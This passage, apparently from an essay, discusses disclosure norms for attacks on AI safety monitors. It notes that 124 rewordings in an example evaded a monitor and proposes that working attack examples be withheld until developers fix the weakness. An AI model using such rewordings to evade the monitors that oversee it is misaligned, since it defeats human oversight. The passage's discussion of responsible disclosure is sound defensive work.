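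Successful tests can also help attackers. The 124 rewordings in the example would show them how to evade the monitor. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind every defence before submitting their paper, then released the code for all their attacks. That was reasonable for academic defences, but a deployed monitor may protect the public from harm, and a developer may need months to replace it.

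Interpretability doesn't seem to have an agreed rule for disclosing successful attacks. A sensible rule would have the tester inform the developer first, publish the failure rate and the general method after a fixed period, and withhold the working examples until the developer has fixed the weakness. A second tester should have access to those examples in the meantime, or outsiders would have to take both the attack and the repair on trust.
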